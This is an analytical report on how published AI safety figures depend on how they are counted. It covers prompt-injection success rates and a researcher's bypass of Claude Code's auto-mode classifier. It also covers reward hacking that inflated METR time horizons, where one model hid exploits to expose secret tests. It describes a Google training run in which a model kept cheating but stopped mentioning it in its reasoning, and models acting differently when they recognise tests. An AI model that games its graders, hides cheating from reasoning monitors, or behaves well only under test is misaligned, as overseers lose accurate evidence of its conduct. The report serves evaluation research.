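Attempts at a single scenario aren't independent either. If the model recognised a trick once, it will probably recognise it again, so a repeat adds little. An attacker that learns from its failures may do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first. These effects push in opposite directions, and the published figures don't separate them. In every case below, the formula predicted too many broken scenarios:

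| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, safeguards on | 9.7% | 200 | over 99.9% | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, browser, safeguards off | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, coding, safeguards off | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use, safeguards off | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

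The last two rows have almost the same success rate per attempt, but the attacker broke nearly a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. That one scenario accounted for all of the roughly 15 successful computer-use attempts. A customer who knew only the rate per attempt would have thought the two uses equally risky. Measuring what a persistent attacker can do requires repeated attempts, so results after many attempts are worth publishing even though they look worse.

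### Two zeros for Claude Opus 5

Coding agents usually ask the user to approve each action that might be risky. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many users click through without reading. Auto mode replaces the requests with probes that scan incoming material for hidden instructions and a classifier that blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans from August 14.

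One of the zeros comes from the July system card. Anthropic tested Opus 5 in Claude Cowork, another of its agent products, on 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each. No attempt succeeded with auto mode on, but attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with all safeguards off and extended thinking on. Anthropic developed this test itself, using attacks by professional red-teamers. The card lists it among the adaptive tests but doesn't state whether the red-teamers had practised against auto mode.

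The other zero comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, the firm that later probed Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times in Claude Code. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, and Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 had the same results.

Although Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs test, keeping the scenarios secret makes it more independent than the browser test. But it is much weaker evidence that auto mode works, because almost all the attacks failed even without auto mode. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer ones. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to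 two successes in 2,160 attempts.

In the browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in one with auto mode. For Claude Mythos 5, the count fell from 71 to zero. These large drops are better evidence for auto mode than either of the zeros for Opus 5, because here auto mode had many attacks to stop.

Anthropic's August article also reports two less favorable results for auto mode. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command and refused 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and missed 11%. In a separate pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier.

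An honest reader could therefore take a failure rate of 0%, 7% or 11% from one article about one product. The 0% counts attacks that succeed from start to finish, which requires the model to fall for the trick and the safeguards to miss it. The 7% and 11% come from tests that begin with the classifier already looking at something dangerous. Anthropic cautioned that the 7% came from deliberately malicious test material and should not be taken as the rate on real traffic, and the same caution applies to the 0%.

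The zeros got most of the attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the browser result and explained that it held only with auto mode on. In July, before the Trajectory Labs result came out, Anthropic's Cat Wu told a conference audience that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison (2026) quoted the remark on August 8 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* and asked for more independent confirmation. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop certain attacks.

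### How much a zero rules out

Zero successes in a test don't mean that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often treat a value of *p* as implausible if it makes this chance less than 5%, which sets an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*.

| Test with auto mode on | What counts as one trial | Trials | Highest plausible rate |
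|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | One attempt | 720 | 0.4% |
| Trajectory Labs | One scenario | 72 | 4% |
| Anthropic's browser test | One attempt | 1,290 | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's browser test | One scenario | 129 | 2.3% |

The bound of 0.4% holds only if the 720 attempts were independent. If the ten runs of each scenario always had the same result, Trajectory Labs would in effect have run only 72 trials, and the bound would be 4%.

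The browser results without safeguards suggest that runs of the same scenario have very similar outcomes. About 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking, all in the same 11 scenarios, where attacks worked roughly 43% of the time. They never worked in the other 118. If successes in the Trajectory Labs test clustered the same way, ten failures would be strong evidence that a scenario was safe, but the test would still cover only 72 scenarios. Up to 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable, and about 1.8% of attempts could succeed. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, which accompanied the earlier Opus 4.5, described a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk. On this estimate, 720 attempts without a success can't rule out a risk of that size.

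Testing more scenarios would lower the 0.4% and 4% bounds, but they would still apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. The calculation treats the scenarios as a random sample of what the product will face, although somebody wrote or selected them. Real attackers don't choose methods at random either. Someone who finds one that works will keep using it, however many others fail.

### The failure and Anthropic's reply

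According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported on August 26 that he had defeated auto mode in Claude Code with Opus 5. He reported success in three of five runs for two configurations of his attack and four of five for a third.

Rehberger warned that these samples were too small to give a general success rate. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, but not with 0.4%. At that rate, three or more successes in five independent runs would happen less than once in a million tries. His attack must have differed in some important way from the 72 scenarios.

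His result is also selected, since he was demonstrating a method he had found to work. That would be a serious flaw in an average over many attacks. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming can also serve as an existence proof that a failure is possible. A single success would have been enough for that purpose.

The failure may not have been a prompt injection in the strict sense. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, at first treated it as one, then agreed with a reader that it didn't fit the classic definition because the model had not followed any malicious instructions. A perfect test of prompt injection could therefore have missed it. Anthropic measured something narrower than what its customers wanted to know, which was whether they could safely run the agent on untrusted material.

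Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and did not treat it as a vulnerability to fix. According to Crosley, the company considers auto mode a convenience feature with no security guarantee, and does not expect its best-effort classifier to catch every determined attack. It regards isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access as the real protection. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the reply as saying that the behaviour was working as designed.

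The reply is consistent with the caveats in the August article, which said that auto mode does not eliminate risk and advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves. It is harder to reconcile with Wu's remark about mitigating every attack. Rehberger saw mixed messages. Crosley considers the reply honest but argues that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product. Crosley is right about the zero, because it describes how the product performed against a particular set of attacks, and customers will face others.

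Anthropic could have made the better argument that auto mode can miss some attacks and still be an improvement, because it replaced a system in which people approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown. That comparison relies on paid testers working in an artificial environment, who may have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

In early September Anthropic released updates that narrowed what auto mode approves on its own. The release notes don't show whether the changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

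### What other developers publish

VentureBeat compared what three developers had disclosed about prompt injection in early 2026:

| Disclosure | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Google, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates by type of task | Yes | Benchmark scores only | Improvement over earlier models only |
| Rates after repeated attempts | Yes, up to 200 | No | No |
| Results with and without safeguards | Yes | No | No |

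VentureBeat later noted that OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. The card reported a robustness score, where higher is better, so readers have to convert it before comparing it with Anthropic's figures.

By August OpenAI was publishing attack success rates for its GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported them separately for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's standing instructions, and for indirect attacks hidden in other material. Anthropic's publications contain outside results for the same models, so the largest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, now has at least six published rates:

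| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, direct attacks | 0.05% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 3.1% |
| OpenAI, indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| Trajectory Labs, with OpenAI's automatic review of actions | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs, with full access and no review | 19.03% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |

The highest of the six rates is 400 times the lowest, and all six could be correct. OpenAI and a competitor could each easily find an accurate number to use in an advertisement.

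The choice of test also reverses the order of OpenAI's own models. In OpenAI's indirect tests, Luna had the best rate at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol had the best rate within 15 attempts at 20.0%, followed by Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%. The different attacks may fully explain the reversal, but the way of counting could also contribute. If Luna's weaknesses are spread thinly over many scenarios and Sol's are concentrated in a few, allowing 15 attempts would raise Luna's rate more than Sol's.

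Anthropic chose to publish the outside results, in which its own models did best. Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that had worked on several models, in collaboration with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The Claude models ran on it without extra safeguards, which if anything put them at a disadvantage. In the Trajectory Labs test, OpenAI's model ran at its maximum reasoning setting and Anthropic's at a lower one. OpenAI also released a new version of its review system shortly before Anthropic published the comparison. Anthropic disclosed these conditions and conceded that the new version could change the results.

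Anthropic's own results are not always comparable over time either. In February it reported that attackers on an older Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking 21.7% of the time within 100 attempts. In July it reported 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5, on a new benchmark. Anthropic had a good reason to retire the old one, since its recent models were close to the best possible score, but a reader comparing the two system cards would see a tenfold improvement that no test had measured. On the new benchmark, the rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

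As with the reports on weapons tests, the company that published the most gave critics the most material to use against it. VentureBeat led its later article with the 31.5% success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser before safeguards, although safeguards had reduced the rate to 0.5%. OpenAI published a single robustness score for GPT-5.5, so there was no similar figure to lead with.

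## GPT-5.4's time horizon: 13 hours or 6, depending on the scoring rule

The time horizon, the best-known metric from the testing organisation METR, measures how much a model can do by itself, whereas an attack success rate measures how well it resists attackers. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours a human expert would need, that a model completes half the time. It matters for safety because a model that can finish long technical projects unaided might also automate AI research or carry out a cyberattack.

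METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in spring 2026 and initially estimated its time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task or its scoring instead of doing the work. When METR rescored the same runs without counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

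*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check. It hires skilled professionals to do most of them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If two people take one hour and four hours, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. For tasks with no reliable human time, METR often uses expert estimates.

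These conventions affect the result. In a January note on the metric's limits, METR (2026) said that using ordinary averages would raise the human times by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer.

The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

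chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

A six-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, so a model may reliably complete some six-hour tasks and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

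### Success half the time, or four times in five

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the length of task at which the curve predicts success four times in five. For any success rate *p*, the horizon is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Its other horizons depend on the slope:

| Required success rate | Horizon with a slope of 0.6 | Horizon with a slope of 1 |
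|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 3 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |

The flatter curve is close to the real one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. A company that advertised the model as capable of a day and a half of expert work would be telling the truth, as would a critic who called it reliable for little more than an hour.

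The 50% and 80% horizons can move in opposite directions. In March, METR (2026) altered Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply, which raised the 80% horizon and lowered the 50% one.

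The right threshold depends on the use. A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again and see immediately whether an attack has worked. For work where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, METR says a model may need a success rate of 98% or more. METR can't measure horizons at 99%, because that would take roughly 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, argues that even METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR's curve doesn't account for how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

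### The disputed successes

METR looks for reward hacking after the runs finish. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. Under its standard rule, METR counts cheating as failure.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports both figures for GPT-5.4 and cites METR's correction as an example of good practice. OpenAI does not say how many runs the reviewers rejected, but the number could have been small. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, a model with a 6-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of six-hour tasks, and a model with a 13-hour horizon succeeds at 61% of them. If the slope stayed the same, reclassifying about one in nine attempts at six-hour tasks as failures would cut the horizon from 13 hours to 6.

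GPT-5.4 would have ranked just above Opus 4.6 with a time horizon of 13 hours, but it ranked well below with 6. METR (2026), the January update to the metric, found that the longest horizon among released models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the difference between the two scoring rules for GPT-5.4 is equivalent to nearly five months of progress.

The effect was far larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its simpler harness. In its June report, METR (2026) published the results under three rules:

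| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. Because the metric was no longer useful for this judgement, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

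### Whether a model that cheats has the ability

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, "rather than solving the task within the expected evaluation constraints". This definition suggests the main argument for the scoring rule, which the June report doesn't defend at length. A task counts as eight hours long because an honest expert took eight hours. A model that finds the answer in a hidden file has done a different and possibly much shorter task, so its success is weak evidence that it can do eight-hour work, and an employer would not pay for that success.

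The opposing argument is that a model can take a shortcut through a task it could have finished honestly. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 30 and passes by cheating in 30. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 40% and a horizon below eight hours. Counting them as successes gives 70%, and discarding them gives 40 out of 70, or 57%. Both of these rates put the horizon above eight hours.

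Each rule relies on an assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Under METR's standard rule, the assumption is that it would have failed all 30 attempts, and under the most generous rule, that it would have passed them all. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model cheats as readily on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, 57% is too high. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of Sol's most informative long tasks.

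The standard rule gives the lowest of the three estimates, so in a safety test it errs on the reassuring side. The cheating can itself also be evidence of danger. Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Evaluators testing whether a model could break the rules of its test environment would count both as successes.

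None of this makes METR's rule wrong for measuring honest work. But METR believes the rate of cheating also depends on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks, so two careful evaluators could get different horizons even with the same scoring rule. An evaluator could learn more by fixing the flaw in a task and running it again. METR did some of this in January, when it removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to hack. When there isn't time for that, evaluators can publish the result under each rule, as METR did for Sol, so that readers can at least see how much depends on the choice.

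### Tools, budgets and missing defenders

METR's estimates also depend on the harness. The simpler of its two main harnesses, ReAct, has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. In the other, Triframe, several copies of the model propose actions, other copies rate them, and the harness carries out only the highest-rated action. METR picks a harness for each model using a small practice set of tasks, then measures the model on a separate, larger set. This avoids the flaw in Chatbot Arena's private testing, where a variant could keep the lucky score that got it selected.

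Developers' own coding tools, despite years of refinement, showed no clear advantage when METR (2026) tested them in February. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, then recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), barely changed its horizon. METR acknowledged that its setup for the two tools was still rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might have done better there.

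The token budget can greatly affect scores on tests of hacking skill. OpenAI's guidance cites a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which models attack a simulated computer network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A score at a given budget is therefore only a lower limit on what the model can do. On its own simulated networks, OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better when the harness preserved important details from earlier in a long run.

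A low success rate can also be alarming if attempts are cheap. An attack that works once in 20 tries at $100 a try costs about $2,000 per success, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to consider the expected cost per success as well as the success rate.

The conditions of a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. Suppose an evaluator switches off a model's safeguards and has it attack a simulated company network with no active defenders, and the model takes over the network in every run. Switching off the safeguards is right for a test of ability. The lack of defenders is harder to interpret, because a real company might notice an intruder and shut it out, or might have nobody watching. The result would be strong evidence that the model can take over that network when it is undefended, but it wouldn't show how often the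 model would succeed against an active security team.

### OpenAI's advice to its evaluators

OpenAI published its guidance for outside evaluators in May 2026. Its central advice is to match the harness to the claim:

| Claim | Setup that OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably use |
| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance |
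| Safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question |

OpenAI also asks evaluators to use Codex as a "common floor" when they test its models' abilities. They can use other harnesses too, but should run at least a baseline through Codex, the tool customers are likely to use.

The technical case for this is good, because weak elicitation can hide a dangerous ability that customers with better tools will then find. The request also goes against one of OpenAI's interests, since a stronger harness can only make its models look more dangerous on a weapons or hacking test. But it may also make them look more impressive, which is good for sales. METR's comparison gives some reason to doubt that Codex raises scores by much, at least for GPT-5, but a floor does little harm if an evaluator's own harness is better.

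The guidance is less convincing on comparisons between companies. OpenAI suggests Codex as an example of a harness that could give every model the same tools, because its code is open. But METR notes that OpenAI has optimised Codex for its own models, just as Anthropic has optimised Claude Code for Claude. A shared harness is fair only if it suits the models about equally well, so one built by a competitor is an odd choice. OpenAI's alternative, several standard harnesses chosen before the test, would be fairer.

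Evaluators' independence is a broader concern, because OpenAI controls early access to its models and their private reasoning, which may make its requests hard to ignore. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI provided the malicious requests. The institute's experts still found a single method that got harmful answers to all of them, and used Codex to build a harness that applied it automatically. A developer's help can therefore lead to results that embarrass it, but supplying the tools, instructions and test questions still gives it a lot of influence over what evaluators find, even if it never asks anyone to change a conclusion.

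The guidance lists details that evaluation reports should include, such as the budget, the harness and the checks for reward hacking. It omits who paid for the evaluation and who could block its publication. METR disclosed such terms in its report on Sol. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR understood informally that the team would check only for confidential information, and said it had changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR later published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under similar terms, and Anthropic used them to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most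 informative.

OpenAI says it hopes the guidance will inform national and international standards. Much of it should, and most of its recommendations for evaluators would make their reports easier to check. A standard for independent evaluation would also have to specify what a developer may require in return for access, and a developer is poorly placed to write that part.

### Whether the tasks still separate the best models

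*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, advises replacing benchmarks that no longer distinguish between models. METR's tasks were close to that point before it tested GPT-5.4. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called the set nearly saturated, only weeks after expanding it from 170 tasks to 228. The larger set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. None was longer than 30 hours.

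With so few hard tasks, the estimates for the best models became uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both of GPT-5.4's figures. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR found it very hard to tell models apart in that range. A handful of tasks could also change an estimate substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done so well on a few machine-learning problems. Anthropic said it had not trained on them. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

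METR also doesn't publish a figure for every model. Its policy is to publish once a model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. Its page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a figure. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity, but they make the chart an incomplete record of the most capable models.

The long-run trend is more robust than any single model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in November, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting people's failed attempts raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis did not test the effect of cheating, which could also change the trend. If newer models cheat more than older ones, as Sol did, counting cheats as failures will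 make progress look slower than counting them as successes.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long tasks take humans with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

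METR updated its measurements on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful.

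Such tasks leave models room to improve, and finding a hidden answer file doesn't help a model when a person judges its work. But if every model fails a task, the result distinguishes models from people without ranking the models. Human judgement also brings back the problem of choosing a scoring rule, because someone at METR has to decide what counts as useful.

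## Gemini 4 Argon: a measured behaviour that moved out of sight

The searches METR uses to flag cheating work best when a model writes down what it is doing. Models that reason before they answer often do this in their written reasoning, or chain of thought, which may contain an open plan to fake a result. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a model wrote less about its shortcuts as training went on, while its solutions showed more signs of taking them.

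The figures appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so they don't measure Argon's own behaviour. Google used the run to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's reasoning.

### How the penalty reached the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, the grader that scores a model's attempts can also penalise shortcuts, such as a program that returns the expected test answers without calculating them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in this run, Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning.

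Suppose a coding task is worth one point, and the grader takes the point away if it detects a shortcut. A model that attempts the task honestly and succeeds 30% of the time averages 0.3 points. If it writes a plan to cheat and then cheats, it earns nothing, because the grader reads the plan. If it cheats without writing the plan, it earns the full point whenever the grader can't recognise the shortcut from the code. Training favours whatever earns the most, so the penalty can remove the plan and leave the cheating, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

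OpenAI had published research on this risk in 2025, before Google's accident. In *CoT Monitoring*, its researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, to catch reward hacking in coding tasks. This could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Light training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with heavier training the agents kept hacking and stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

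### What each percentage counts

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage with Google's results. It contains three measurements, each with a different denominator:

| Result | What Google counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Down 61% | Terms related to hacking | How often they appeared at the start of training |
| Up 26% | Features of solutions that are associated with reward hacking | How often they appeared at the start of training |
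| From 11.2% to 36.4% | Reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them | All reward hacks at that stage of training |

A team that tracked only the hacking terms would have reported an improvement. It had introduced a penalty to reduce shortcuts, and mentions of shortcuts had fallen by more than half, so the measurement would have given it no reason to look further.

The 61% is a fall in the number of words, not in the number of hacks the model admitted to. A model can use fewer of these words per hack. It may also use them when it considers a shortcut and rejects it, so some of the decline could come from attempts that involved no hack. If the 61% were a fall in admitted hacks, the other percentages would imply that total hacking had dropped by nearly half, which doesn't fit the 26% rise in suspicious features.

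If the number of hacks rose in line with the suspicious features, 1,000 hacks at the start of training would have changed like this:

| Type of hack | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On this estimate, hacks that the model mentioned fell by only 10%, while silent hacks roughly quadrupled. All these figures are relative, so they don't show whether the model hacked in one task out of ten or one out of a thousand. The 26% is also based on indirect signs of hacking, some of which might appear in an unusual but honest solution.

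The silent share would also be misleading on its own, because it could make an improvement look like a setback. If total hacking had fallen by more than 69%, there would have been fewer silent hacks at the end than at the start, even though their share had more than tripled.

A monitor that reads reasoning records:

recorded hacks = actual hacks × share that the model mentions

In Google's run, the share mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. That drop alone would have cut the recorded number by 28%, even if the model's behaviour had not changed. A developer who sees the recorded number fall can't tell which of the two factors changed without measuring one separately.

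Google could separate them because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. It also looked at a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden. Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant there, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the 61% fall. It is weaker evidence about the 26% rise in suspicious solutions, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit its grader even if nobody penalises the reasoning.

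### The policy Google drew from it

Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa gave the run as an example of why. The policy makes shortcuts harder to correct. When a model openly plans one, the developer has to detect and discourage it in the finished work rather than train the model not to write such plans. The policy also can't rule out accidents like this one, so someone has to keep checking which parts of a model's output each grader receives.

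Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says readable reasoning is worth protecting because it helps researchers study more powerful systems, work out what happened after an incident, and build better monitors. Google DeepMind had published methods that it says let companies keep reasoning readable for longer.

A related ability, how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, had no established test until recently. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the CoTControl benchmark did not exist yet. A model with this control may not use it to conceal anything, and Google's small run shows only what one kind of training pressure did. But a developer who relies on written reasoning as evidence would want to know how easily the model can change it.

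Google had little to lose by staying silent about the run, because no product depended on it and outsiders could not have discovered the mistake. Google published both the fall in hacking terms and the rise in silent hacks, which gave other developers a concrete reason to check their own training.

### Tests that a model recognises

Dragan and Popa also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. This result is reassuring to the extent that the model would behave the same way outside a test. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested, may behave well in the test but not in ordinary use.

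Anthropic measured this awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, sets out the results from the system card:

| Model | Audit transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 43% is a share of transcripts from automated audits of the model's behaviour, not of conversations with customers. For each transcript, an investigator uses interpretability tools, which translate some of the model's internal activity into a readable form. A judge then scores the evidence of test awareness in these readouts from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means there is no sign of it, and scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. A score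 of 6 or more means the readouts link the awareness to a concrete choice or action. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score at least 6.

Unlike a search of the written reasoning, this method can detect awareness that the model never puts into words. But it depends on the tools and the judge interpreting the internal activity correctly. The 43% excludes transcripts where the model recognised a test but did not act on it, so the share with any awareness may be considerably higher.

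cheema has two complaints about the card. One is that its wording and incomplete disclosure make it unclear how common awareness is. The more serious complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. A score of 6 means that awareness influenced a choice, but not whether the choice was better or worse than it would otherwise have been, or by how much. Anthropic's own constitution for Claude permits the model to suspect a test and asks it to behave consistently anyway. The frequency of awareness can't show whether Mythos 5.2 meets that standard.

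The missing effect matters for comparisons between models. Suppose two models misbehave in 3% of transcripts when they don't suspect a test, and never misbehave when awareness shapes their choices. If awareness shapes 32% of the first model's transcripts and 43% of the second's, their measured rates of misbehaviour will be 2.0% and 1.7%. The second model would seem about a sixth safer, although the two behave identically when neither suspects a test. The gap in measured rates could be larger in practice, because a model is probably most likely to recognise the scenarios with the most obvious temptations.

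Awareness can also distort a score in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web research test and decrypted the answers, which could have made it look more capable than it was. An evaluator who knows only that a model recognised a test can't tell whether to correct the score up or down.

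### An outside estimate of the effect

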